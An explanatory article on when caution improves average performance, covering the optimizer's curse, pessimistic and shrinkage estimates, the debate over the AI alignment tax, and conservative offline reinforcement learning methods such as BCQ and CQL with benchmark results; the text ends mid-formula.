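# When conservatism raises average performance and when it lowers it

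## What does it mean for caution to raise average performance?

Conservatism, in decision-making and machine learning, is any deliberate restraint on a decision or a training run. An engineer may distrust an estimate based on little data, plan for the worst conditions a machine could face, or keep a new system close to one that already works. People usually adopt such restraints for safety and expect them to reduce ordinary performance. Sometimes the reduction is large, but in several fields, including control engineering and the training of AI systems from recorded data, restrained methods have performed better on average than unrestrained ones.

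At first glance, it seems impossible for caution to raise average performance. The best option in a restricted set cannot score higher than the best option in the full set, because the full set contains everything in the restricted set. Using a penalty instead of a restriction doesn't help, because maximising a score minus a penalty never produces a higher score than maximising the score alone.

Caution can raise average performance because people can rarely optimise the true result directly. Instead they optimise a proxy, an estimated or learned quantity that stands in for the true goal, such as a forecast of profit or a model's prediction of which answer a person would prefer. Suppose option A has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 4, while option B has a proxy score of 8 and a true value of 7. An unrestricted search picks A. A rule that excludes A leads to B, which scores 2 points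 lower on the proxy but has 3 points more true value. The theorem about restricted sets still holds for the proxy score, but it doesn't apply to the true value of the option chosen.

Had A's true value been 10, the same rule would have lowered performance by 3 points. If the proxy matched the truth everywhere, a restraint could at best leave performance unchanged. So caution helps when the proxy makes large errors on the options that the restraint excludes or marks down. There is some reason to expect errors there, since searching for the highest estimate tends to pick options whose estimates are too high.

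Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the true result falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In a small example constructed in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy (a rule for choosing actions) differs from its starting policy in only one state, and earns more proxy reward but less true reward. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analysed this danger for policies learned from a fixed dataset. They showed that guaranteeing a near-optimal choice from raw estimates may require data informative about every policy, because a single badly overestimated policy can be chosen over better ones.

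### Three ways to hold back

Pessimism means lowering uncertain estimates before choosing. The chooser maximises P(x) − λ·u(x), where P(x) is the proxy score of option x, u(x) measures how uncertain that score is, and λ sets the degree of caution. If A's score of 10 rests on three observations and B's score of 8 rests on three hundred, subtracting 5 from A and 1 from B for uncertainty puts B ahead, 7 to 5.

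Worst-case planning starts from a set of ways the world might be, given what the planner knows. The planner works out how each option would fare in the least favourable of those worlds and picks the one with the best worst-case result. Buckman and colleagues state their "pessimism principle" this way: choose the policy that "acts optimally in the worst possible world". Worst-case planning and pessimism overlap, because an option's lowest value across the plausible worlds is a marked-down estimate, and the markdown is usually largest where the data are least informative. But a penalty requires the user to supply a number for each option's uncertainty, while worst-case planning requires an explicit set of worlds, and a carelessly wide set can make every option look terrible.

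The remaining form limits change from a trusted default. The chooser maximises P(x) − β·D(x, x₀), where x₀ is the default, D measures the distance from it and β sets the strength of the penalty. When developers fine-tune a language model, the default is normally the model they started from, known as the reference policy. They often use a KL penalty, which grows with the statistical distance between the two models' outputs. This method doesn't require an uncertainty estimate for each option, but it assumes that the proxy is reliable near the default and less reliable far away. That is often reasonable, since the data behind the proxy tend to come from near the default, but staying close to a poor default can sacrifice a lot of performance.

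In all three, the restraint can be turned off by setting λ or β to zero, or by using a set of worlds with one member, so it is possible, at least in principle, to test what the restraint contributes.

### Average over what?

Average performance is the expected true result over a population, and worst-case performance is the true result in the least favourable case of a set. Neither term has a definite meaning until the population or set is specified. For a policy learned from recorded data, the population may be all the datasets that the same process could have produced, and a method can outperform another on average across those datasets but do worse on the one actually collected. For a drone controller designed with only a rough estimate of the drone's mass, the population may be all the drones that fit the measurements. For a language model, the population may be a collection of tasks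 or the people who use the model, and caution can raise the average over one while lowering it over the other.

Whether training raises or lowers average performance can depend on which tasks are averaged, as it did for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, reports that the first version scored worse than before on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. But on prompts from OpenAI's playground, human evaluators preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. The training therefore lowered the average over those benchmarks but raised the average over the playground prompts, by enough to outweigh a hundredfold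 difference in size.

If one designer exactly maximises average performance over a population, a designer who guards against the worst member of that population cannot achieve a higher average over it. This follows from the theorem about restricted sets. When a worst-case design does perform better on average, its rival was either optimised for something else, such as performance on a single estimated model, or optimised for a different population from the one used in the test.

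### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call the expected loss from caution the alignment tax, or safety tax, meaning the capability or usefulness that a system loses because its developers made it safer. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, both early writers on aligning AI with human intentions. Early uses covered more than lost capability. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning adds time*, argued that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, discussed what is lost by insisting on aligned systems and how to reduce that loss. The reference entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong counts developer time, computing power and performance, on a scale that runs from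 "No Tax" to "Max Tax" and has no values below zero.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They tested language models of different sizes with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every size. The same prompt therefore raised or lowered performance depending on the model's size and the test. Askell and colleagues warned that interventions more intensive than this very mild one might still reduce performance.

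Leike later separated lost performance from development effort and delay before release. If the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned model's score of Z, the shortfall is a performance tax. If it scores higher, the tax is negative. Leike also proposed converting the tax into money by counting the extra computing power the aligned model needs when used to reach Z. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

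More recent papers mostly still use the tax to mean lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after, so a negative tax is a gain. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the same comparison to reasoning, so there is no tax if the model reasons at least as well as it did before safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of putting a technique into practice, which is closer to the older, broader usage. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition assumes a loss, when only measurement can show whether there is one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes the better approach of measuring safety, fit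 with people's preferences and task performance together, without presuming a loss.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax geometrically. It treats a model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space, where one direction, v, corresponds to more safety and another, c, to more of some capability. The KL penalty limits how far training can move the point. The tax rate for that capability is the squared cosine of the angle between v and c. When the two directions are at right angles, the rate is 0, and developers can increase safety without affecting the capability.

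Squaring the cosine removes its sign, however. The rate is 1 when v and c point in opposite directions, so that each gain in safety reduces capability, and also when they point in the same direction, so that the two rise together. Young describes a rate of 1 as forcing a loss, which fits only the opposed case, though a separate corollary in the paper, labelled "negative tax", covers improvements in capability that also add to safety. The squared rate therefore measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled, but the unsquared cosine is needed to tell whether safety training helps or hurts capability.

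### Can the tax be negative?

A negative alignment tax is a gain in capability or usefulness that a safety measure produces. Researchers at the company AE Studio argued for the idea in a September 2024 forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF made models less toxic, but every leading laboratory adopted it because it also made the models more useful. The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that RLHF improved the performance of large models but reduced that of models below about 10 billion parameters. It also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning helps both safety and capability. That example is weak because OpenAI's public documentation did not make clear whether it had trained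 o1 that way.

The most useful objection came from a commenter who argued that the implementation determines whether a safety technique raises or lowers performance, and that the safety part itself can at best leave performance unchanged. For example, an AI agent may well become more effective if it reviews each planned action before carrying it out. But reviewing ethical consequences as well as effectiveness takes slightly longer than reviewing effectiveness alone, so the safety part slows the agent slightly. The commenter made the same argument about RLHF, saying that capability would probably not suffer if raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The AE Studio researchers replied by distinguishing techniques that developers can use for either safety or capability from techniques that inherently improve both, and they put RLHF in the second group.

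In effect, the two sides were using different baselines. RLHF clearly improves performance over a raw pretrained model. It may well reduce performance relative to a model that received the same feedback training for helpfulness alone, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the safety measure. Another commenter made this point about GPT-4, which the post had described as both more useful and more aligned than its base version. GPT-4's later training taught it both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones, so the gain from learning to answer could hide a loss from learning to refuse.

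Other commenters raised drawbacks that no benchmark would measure. They argued that a laboratory might have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere, and that even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average, a safe transformative system could remain harder to build than a dangerous one. The AE Studio researchers accepted this last point. In a February 2025 follow-up, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, they listed ten papers as evidence of alignment techniques that improve performance, while granting that not every technique would. But several of the listed techniques, such as training on critiques or step-by-step feedback in mathematics, make answers more accurate without restraining the model. Another paper on the list is about mitigating the alignment tax of RLHF, which implies that RLHF had lowered performance.

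### A fair comparison

The right comparison is the one in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, between two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and one not. For a training method, this means comparing two runs with the same data and computing power, one with the restraint and one without, and measuring both results on the true goal.

Few of the comparisons above meet that standard. Askell and colleagues came close, but when they added the prompt they also reformatted each problem as a conversation with an assistant, and they found that formatting alone could change Lambada scores much more than the prompt did. In papers that compare a model before and after safety training, some of the measured drop may have nothing to do with safety, because further training on almost anything can erode earlier skills. A control model given the same amount of extra training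 on ordinary material would show how much of the drop comes from further training alone.

The true goal is easy to measure in a simulator but hard to measure for a language model, so researchers use human ratings, benchmark scores or a second learned model of people's preferences. These are also proxies, but a proxy that the training did not optimise is much better evidence than the one it did. A restrained method also has an extra setting for the strength of the restraint, and setting it to zero removes the restraint. A researcher who chooses this setting by looking at the final test results will therefore never find that caution lowers performance, however useless it is. The researcher has to choose the setting using information that a user would have before deployment.

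## How can marking down uncertain options improve the average result?

Suppose a company estimates the profit from thirty projects and funds the one with the highest estimate. Even if the analysts' errors average out to zero across all thirty, the funded project will on average earn less than they forecast. A project may top the list because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

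The average disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose several options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the average disappointment. With thirty, it is about 2, according to the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the disappointment.

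The disappointment shrinks when some options are better than others, because the better ones need less luck to get the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The average disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%.

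Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### When does the curse lead to a worse choice?

An overestimated winner may still be the best choice. As the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the chooser may be deciding well and only forecasting too optimistically. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the choice from the forecast for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. Regret, the loss from launching the wrong version, depends only on which version the company picks, however wrong the forecast. In the paper's simulations of two versions measured with equal noise,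 picking the one with the higher average gave the lowest regret whenever the versions truly differed. Corrections often improved the forecast, but some widened the margin of error so much that a manager might reject a version that would have helped.

Marking down uncertain options can improve a choice only if some options are more uncertain than others. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* that if every action is equally uncertain, the pessimistic choice is the same as the greedy one, meaning the action with the highest estimate, because marking down every option by the same amount doesn't change their order.

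When uncertainty varies, picking the highest estimate favours the noisiest options, because their estimates vary most and only the high ones get picked. A commenter on the forum post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest label in the commenter's draw was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken a box of 45 coins instead of the box of 50.

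### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The standard form of pessimism measures uncertainty by the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. It chooses the option with the highest value of

estimate − c × standard error,

where a larger c means more caution. The result is called a lower confidence bound because, for a large enough c, the true value is unlikely to lie below it.

Suppose there are eleven actions. Ten are each truly worth 0.5, but each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The eleventh is known to be worth exactly 0.6. Under the greedy rule, the known action is chosen only if all ten estimates fall below 0.6. The probability of this is 0.69 for each estimate and 0.025 for all ten. The chooser therefore nearly always takes an action worth 0.5 and earns about 0.50 on average, although the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.81.

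If the chooser subtracts two standard errors, or 0.4, from each of the ten uncertain estimates, a poorly measured action needs an original estimate above 1.0 to beat the known one. The chance that none of the ten has an estimate that high is 94%, so the average result rises to 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.5, or about 0.59.

If the known action is worth only 0.4, the greedy rule still averages about 0.50, because at least one of the ten estimates almost always exceeds 0.4. The pessimist now chooses a poorly measured action only if its estimate exceeds 0.8. Half the time none of the ten does, and the pessimist takes the inferior known action, so its average is about 0.45. The penalty that raised the average in the earlier case therefore lowers it here, even though the measurement errors are the same.

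| Standard errors subtracted | Average result if the known action is worth 0.6 | Average result if the known action is worth 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.406 |

In this example, pessimism changes the average by the increase in the probability of choosing the known action, multiplied by that action's value minus 0.5. The penalty always makes the known action more likely to be chosen, so it helps only if that action is better than the others.

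The size of the penalty also matters. Subtracting one standard error captures about half of the possible gain in the favourable case and loses almost nothing in the unfavourable one. Theorists often use larger penalties because they want every option's true value to lie within its margin at once. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula in which c grows slowly with the number of options. For eleven options and a 5% chance of error, c is about 3.3. With that penalty, the chooser in the example would nearly always take the known action, whether it was worth 0.6 or 0.4.

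### What the rule guarantees

Large penalties limit how much the chooser can lose by missing the best option. Suppose every true value lies within c standard errors of its estimate, and the chooser picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus c standard errors. The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most 2c standard errors below its true value. The chooser therefore loses at most 2c times the standard error of the best option, however badly the other options were measured.

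The greedy rule has a weaker guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses choices based on a learned reward, and its bound on the greedy rule's loss depends on the largest estimation error among all candidate actions.

When the known action is worth 0.6, it is the best option and its value has no error, so the pessimist loses nothing as long as the true values lie within the margins. When it is worth 0.4, the poorly measured options are the best ones. With c = 2, the bound on the pessimist's loss is then 0.8, which is useless because the loss can be at most 0.1.

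Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in general. They compared the pessimistic and greedy rules with an optimistic one that adds the margin instead of subtracting it. The three rules have nearly equal worst-case performance over all problems, but they differ on individual problems. Pessimism does well when the well-measured options include a good one, and optimism does well when all the bad options are well measured. In their simulations with two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won half the time. Pessimism won a larger share as the number of options grew, because they had picked the well-measured options at random and a large random group is likely to include a good one. This is an argument for pessimism, but it fails if people have mostly measured bad options.

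They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss is larger than another reasonable rule's by an arbitrarily large factor. An argument for pessimism therefore needs assumptions about which problems the chooser is likely to face.

### The Bayesian argument against pessimism

A Bayesian chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the options might be worth, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior mean is an option's expected true value given the data. If the prior and the model of the measurement errors are correct, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives the best possible average result.

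Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves that a pessimistic rule can't do better on average than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean from the same data. For any particular dataset, the option with the highest posterior mean has, by definition, an expected true value at least as high as that of any other option, including the one a pessimistic rule would choose. Because this holds for every dataset, it also holds on average over all datasets and all problems drawn from the prior.

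Posterior means also avoid the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate. A raw estimate is right on average for a fixed true value, but the chooser sees only the estimates and chooses from them. A correct posterior mean is right on average given those estimates, so picking the highest one adds no bias.

In the eleven-action example, a chooser with the correct prior knows that each of the ten uncertain actions is worth 0.5 and ignores their noisy estimates. This chooser earns 0.6 by taking the known action when it is worth 0.6, and 0.5 by taking any of the others when the known action is worth 0.4. Pessimism improved on the greedy rule in the first case only because it partly corrected estimates that were far too high. In a one-shot choice, pessimism can raise the average only by fixing estimates that are not correct posterior means.

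Aouali also simulated both rules with the same correct posterior, and the greedy rule did better on average. The pessimistic rule subtracted more than three posterior standard deviations, so the simulations tested only a heavy penalty, but the proof also covers light penalties.

The argument doesn't cover every reason for caution. Someone who cares more about avoiding disasters than about the average result may reasonably accept a lower average. When choices repeat, there is reason to mark uncertain options down less, because trying one also provides information for later choices.

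### Shrinkage

Shrinkage applies the Bayesian idea without adding a preference for certainty. It replaces each estimate with a weighted average of the estimate itself and the mean of the population the option came from:

shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × population mean.

If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the correct weight for an estimate is w = τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose options are worth 0.5 on average, τ is 0.1 and s is 0.2. The weight is then 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. An estimate of 0.81 falls to 0.56, and an estimate of 0.20 rises to 0.44.

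Pessimism would lower both. Shrinkage and the lower-confidence-bound rule differ most on an option that nobody has measured, which has an infinite standard error. Shrinkage treats it as average, while the lower-confidence-bound rule excludes it. The two methods agree more closely when untested options come from a poor population. For example, most random changes to a working machine make it worse, so the right prior for an untested change is low.

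Shrinkage can change the ranking of options only if their weights or population means differ. Otherwise, all the estimates move towards the same point by the same proportion and stay in the same order. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that the usual illustration, in which every option has the same true value, is a special case, and that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. If they vary widely, a high estimate probably reflects a high true value. In the formula, this wide variation is a large τ, which brings w close to 1 and leaves the estimates almost unchanged.

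In practice, τ and the population mean are unknown. Empirical Bayes estimates both from the options themselves. If the estimates vary more than measurement error can explain, the method counts the excess as real differences. Applied to the ten uncertain actions in the example, it would find no excess in about 56% of samples and, correctly, shrink all ten to their common average. In the remaining samples, it would count some of the noise as real differences. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate of τ is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

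A wrong prior removes the guarantee, but the method may still be useful. Aouali added errors to the prior in simulated problems. Performance fell as the errors grew, but the method still beat the strongest competing method tested, especially when there were many actions. Errors in the prior's means did more damage than errors in its spread.

### Why learned estimates need repair

Machine-learning systems often choose between options using a value function, which predicts the future reward from an action, or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. These predictions are rarely correct posterior means. If they were, penalising uncertainty could only lower the average result.

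Training usually produces a single network that fits the data well. A posterior mean would average the predictions of all the networks that are plausible given the data, weighted by their probability. Where data are plentiful, these networks mostly agree, so the single network's prediction is close to the posterior mean. For an option absent from the data, a single network may predict almost anything, whereas a correct posterior mean would fall back on the prior. Exact posteriors are available for simple models, such as Aouali's linear models with normal errors, but large networks need approximations.

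Developers use techniques that work like shrinkage, such as penalising large weights in the network, but they usually tune these techniques so that the network predicts well on data like its training data. A system that then searches for the highest prediction moves away from those data, and Xiao and colleagues identify this mismatch as a cause of overestimated values. The search may also cover an enormous number of possible answers or plans, which worsens the optimiser's curse. Training a value function also often bases one estimate on the highest of several others, which passes the overestimate along. Pessimistic value iteration addresses this by applying a penalty at every step.

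A standard error covers only some of these mistakes. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more ratings will reduce the reward model's statistical uncertainty without making it more accurate about which answers are correct. A penalty for that uncertainty would then do little to correct the error.

Pessimism can therefore improve results when estimates are poor, but it isn't guaranteed to. The greedy chooser's estimates were equally bad in both versions of the eleven-action example, and pessimism helped in only one. With recorded data, whether pessimism helps depends largely on who produced the records. Skilled operators mostly take good actions, so the well-measured options are likely to be good. Records from a poor operator, however, may contain plenty of data on bad actions and almost none on better ones.

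## Why did pessimism raise average returns in offline reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment (the position of a robot's joints, for example), uses its policy to choose an action and receives a reward. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

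The value function Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew Q for the best policy could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest Q.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset instead of by the usual trial and error, because experiments can be dangerous or expensive. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples, since accurate simulators of patients, users and students are hard to build. The standard objective is expected return, so caution counts in a method's favor only if it raises that average.

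### How one bad guess spreads

Q-learning, the basis of many of these methods, works through the recorded steps one at a time. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The learner moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The data supply r and s′, but the maximum covers every action in s′, including actions that nobody took there. For those actions, the network extrapolates a value from other states and actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The extrapolated values can be too high or too low, but the maximum tends to pick those that are too high, so the optimiser's curse affects every update.

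Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent in state A can either stop for a reward of 9 or move through B to C, with no reward on the way. At C, the recorded action gives a reward of 10. An unrecorded action gives only 5, but the network estimates 15. The update gives B a value of 0.9 × 15, or 13.5, and then gives moving from A to B a value of 12.15. The agent therefore gives up a reward of 9 for a path that returns 0.81 × 5, or about 4. Its data about stopping at A were accurate, but the update carried the overestimate at C back to A.

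In a neural network, the error can also compound, because raising the value of one action tends to raise the values of similar actions, including the overrated one, which raises the next round of targets. An agent that could experiment would try the overrated action, receive 5 and correct its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation may even help such an agent by encouraging it to explore. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way.

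They demonstrated the problem with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million recorded steps from an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it estimated that they had higher values, and it failed to learn the task.

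Offline learning can fail for reasons other than missing actions. Jiang and Xie describe a case in which repeated updates diverge even with unlimited data and no maximum in the target. The learner can represent the correct value function but not some of the targets it has to fit along the way. More data wouldn't fix this, and a penalty for scarce data isn't designed to address this problem.

### Repairing the target

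Fujimoto and colleagues proposed taking the maximum only over actions that appear in the data:

target = r + γ × max over recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′).

In the example, C is then worth 10 and moving from A to B is worth 8.1, so the agent correctly stops and collects 9. They proved that if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete runs, the learned policy does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that collected the data.

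A robot with continuous movements almost never returns to exactly the same state, so this rule needs an approximation. The algorithm BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data, adjusts each proposal slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ roughly imitates the data if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which lowers the estimated value of states where the networks disagree.

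In the researchers' tests, BCQ was the only algorithm to match or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. For one dataset, they replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ performed far better than these demonstrations, so it was doing more than copying them. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that when a single policy had produced all the data, the offline algorithms of the time failed to beat that policy.

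Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, allows any action but lowers the estimates of suspicious ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the value function to minimise

α × [average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of recorded actions] + ½ × average squared error against the target.

The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest action values. The next term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Together they mainly lower the values of actions that have high estimates but rarely appear in the data, and α sets the strength of the effect. If α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. The α needed for this bound falls as the dataset grows. The bound applies to the policy's average over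 actions, so the estimate for an individual action may still be too high. Kumar and colleagues accepted this because forcing every estimate below the true value would make the method more conservative than necessary.

CQL doesn't calculate how uncertain each estimate is. Pessimistic value iteration does, and subtracts the result at every update:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − α × u(s, a).

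Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the likely error in that update, and α ranges from 0 (no pessimism) to 1. If the learner can count how often each action appears in each state, u is inversely proportional to the square root of that count, so four times as many recordings halve the penalty. The learner applies a penalty at each poorly recorded state that a plan crosses.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that this penalty is the bonus that online agents use to encourage exploration, with the sign reversed. They show that it removes the loss from spurious correlation, which occurs when a poor course of action happens to look good in the few recordings of it. They also show that no method can remove the loss from having too little data about the best policy.

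Many algorithms use a simpler penalty for departing from the typical behaviour in the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a crude uncertainty penalty that ignores how much data there are, so an algorithm that uses it may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. They also describe a dataset with a few expert runs and many random ones. A learner that imitates the whole dataset gets worse as random runs are added, while one that penalises uncertainty behaves much as it would with the expert runs alone.

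### What happened to average returns

D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated tasks, became the standard test for these methods. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with simple imitation and with soft actor-critic (SAC), the unrestricted algorithm on which they had built CQL. They used six kinds of data for each of three simulated robots. The table averages their published scores over the robots.

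| Source of the data | SAC | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random policy | 15.3 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| Partly trained policy | −0.9 | 23.9 | 60.5 |
| Training history of a partly trained policy | 1.0 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| Expert | −0.5 | 113.9 | 122.9 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 1.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 |
| Random policy and expert | 19.8 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| All 18 datasets | 6.1 | 36.6 | 71.7 |

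SAC beat CQL on only one of the 18 datasets, by half a point. But imitation, which uses no value function, also scored 30 points more than SAC on average, so copying the data was enough to achieve nearly half of CQL's lead over SAC. CQL's advantage over imitation is clearest on the mixture of random and expert runs, where imitation copies both kinds of run while CQL mostly picks out the good actions.

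The SAC and imitation scores came from an earlier paper and probably contain a copying error, because two different datasets for one robot have identical scores for every method except CQL. But correcting one row would change an average over 18 datasets by only a few points, and CQL leads SAC by 66.

SAC came close to CQL only on the random data, which contain a wide variety of actions. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found the same pattern in D4RL results, where SAC did better than a random policy only when the dataset covered many states and actions.

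The results on harder tasks were similar. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by joining parts of different recorded routes. SAC scored zero on all six datasets. On the two datasets from the simplest maze, imitation scored 65 and 55, while CQL scored 74 and 84. Imitation scored zero in the larger mazes, and CQL scored about 15 in the largest.

BCQ also outperformed unrestricted learning. In *D4RL* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, BCQ had a raw return of 4,768 on a running-robot task with data from a partly trained policy. Imitation's return was 4,196, and unrestricted SAC's was negative. The pessimistic methods did worse in one small maze, where SAC scored 146, BCQ 42 and CQL 32.

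Kumar and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using recordings of Atari games. On Qbert and Asterix, CQL's advantage over QR-DQN, a standard unrestricted learner, shrank with more data, because more data leaves fewer large errors for pessimism to correct. On Qbert, CQL scored 14,012 against QR-DQN's 384 with 1% of the recordings, and 13,856 against 7,091 with 10%. On Asterix, CQL led 592 to 166 with 1% but trailed 156 to 189 with 10%.

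All of these comparisons use mean returns. *CORL* (2022), a library of offline algorithms, describes the usual procedure, which is to train for a million steps, run the policy for ten episodes on most tasks (100 on some mazes) and report the scaled score. A rare disaster affects this score only by lowering the mean. So CQL, which was designed around a lower bound, succeeded on a measure of average performance.

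More recent work has tested whether already conservative methods benefit from more pessimism. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started with TD3+BC, which keeps the learned policy close to the data. They estimated each action's value with two networks and subtracted half the difference between the estimates from their average to get a lower bound. During training, they moved the policy's actions a short distance in the direction that raised this bound.

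The average score rose from 75.3 to 78.1 on nine robot datasets and from 27 to above 70 on the six AntMaze datasets. On NeoRL-2, a newer benchmark that includes realistic difficulties such as time delays, it rose from 64.1 to 66.5 over seven tasks, although the score fell on one task. TD3+BC is already conservative, so these results show the benefit of adding more pessimism and provide little evidence about how an unrestricted learner would have done.

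Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to more accurate value estimates, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. On one running-robot dataset, the average error fell from 133 to 17, yet the score also fell, from 48.3 to 46.4. On one medium maze, the error fell only from 110 to 79, but the score rose from 10.6 to 87.4. This is probably because accuracy matters only when it changes which action looks best.

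### Why data on one good policy can be enough

Buckman and colleagues explain why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. For any set of options, the loss from choosing the one with the highest estimate is at most

min over x of [shortfall of x + underestimate of x] + max over x of [overestimate of x],

where the shortfall of x is how much worse it is than the best option. The minimum is small if there is one good option that the learner doesn't underrate by much. The maximum is small only if the learner doesn't greatly overrate any option at all. In reinforcement learning the options are whole policies, of which there are usually far more than any dataset could test. Pessimism accepts larger underestimates in exchange for smaller overestimates.

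The same asymmetry determines what the data must contain. Jiang and Xie measure how well the data cover each policy with a number C. For each pair of a state and an action, they divide how often the policy would visit the pair by how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If every pair the policy uses appears at least half as often in the data as in the policy's own runs, C is at most 2. If the policy uses a pair that never appears in the data, C is infinite.

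For a neutral learner, which takes its estimates at face value, the guaranteed limit on the loss is proportional to

√(largest C of any policy / number of recorded steps).

For a suitable pessimistic learner, it is proportional to

√(C of the comparison policy / number of recorded steps),

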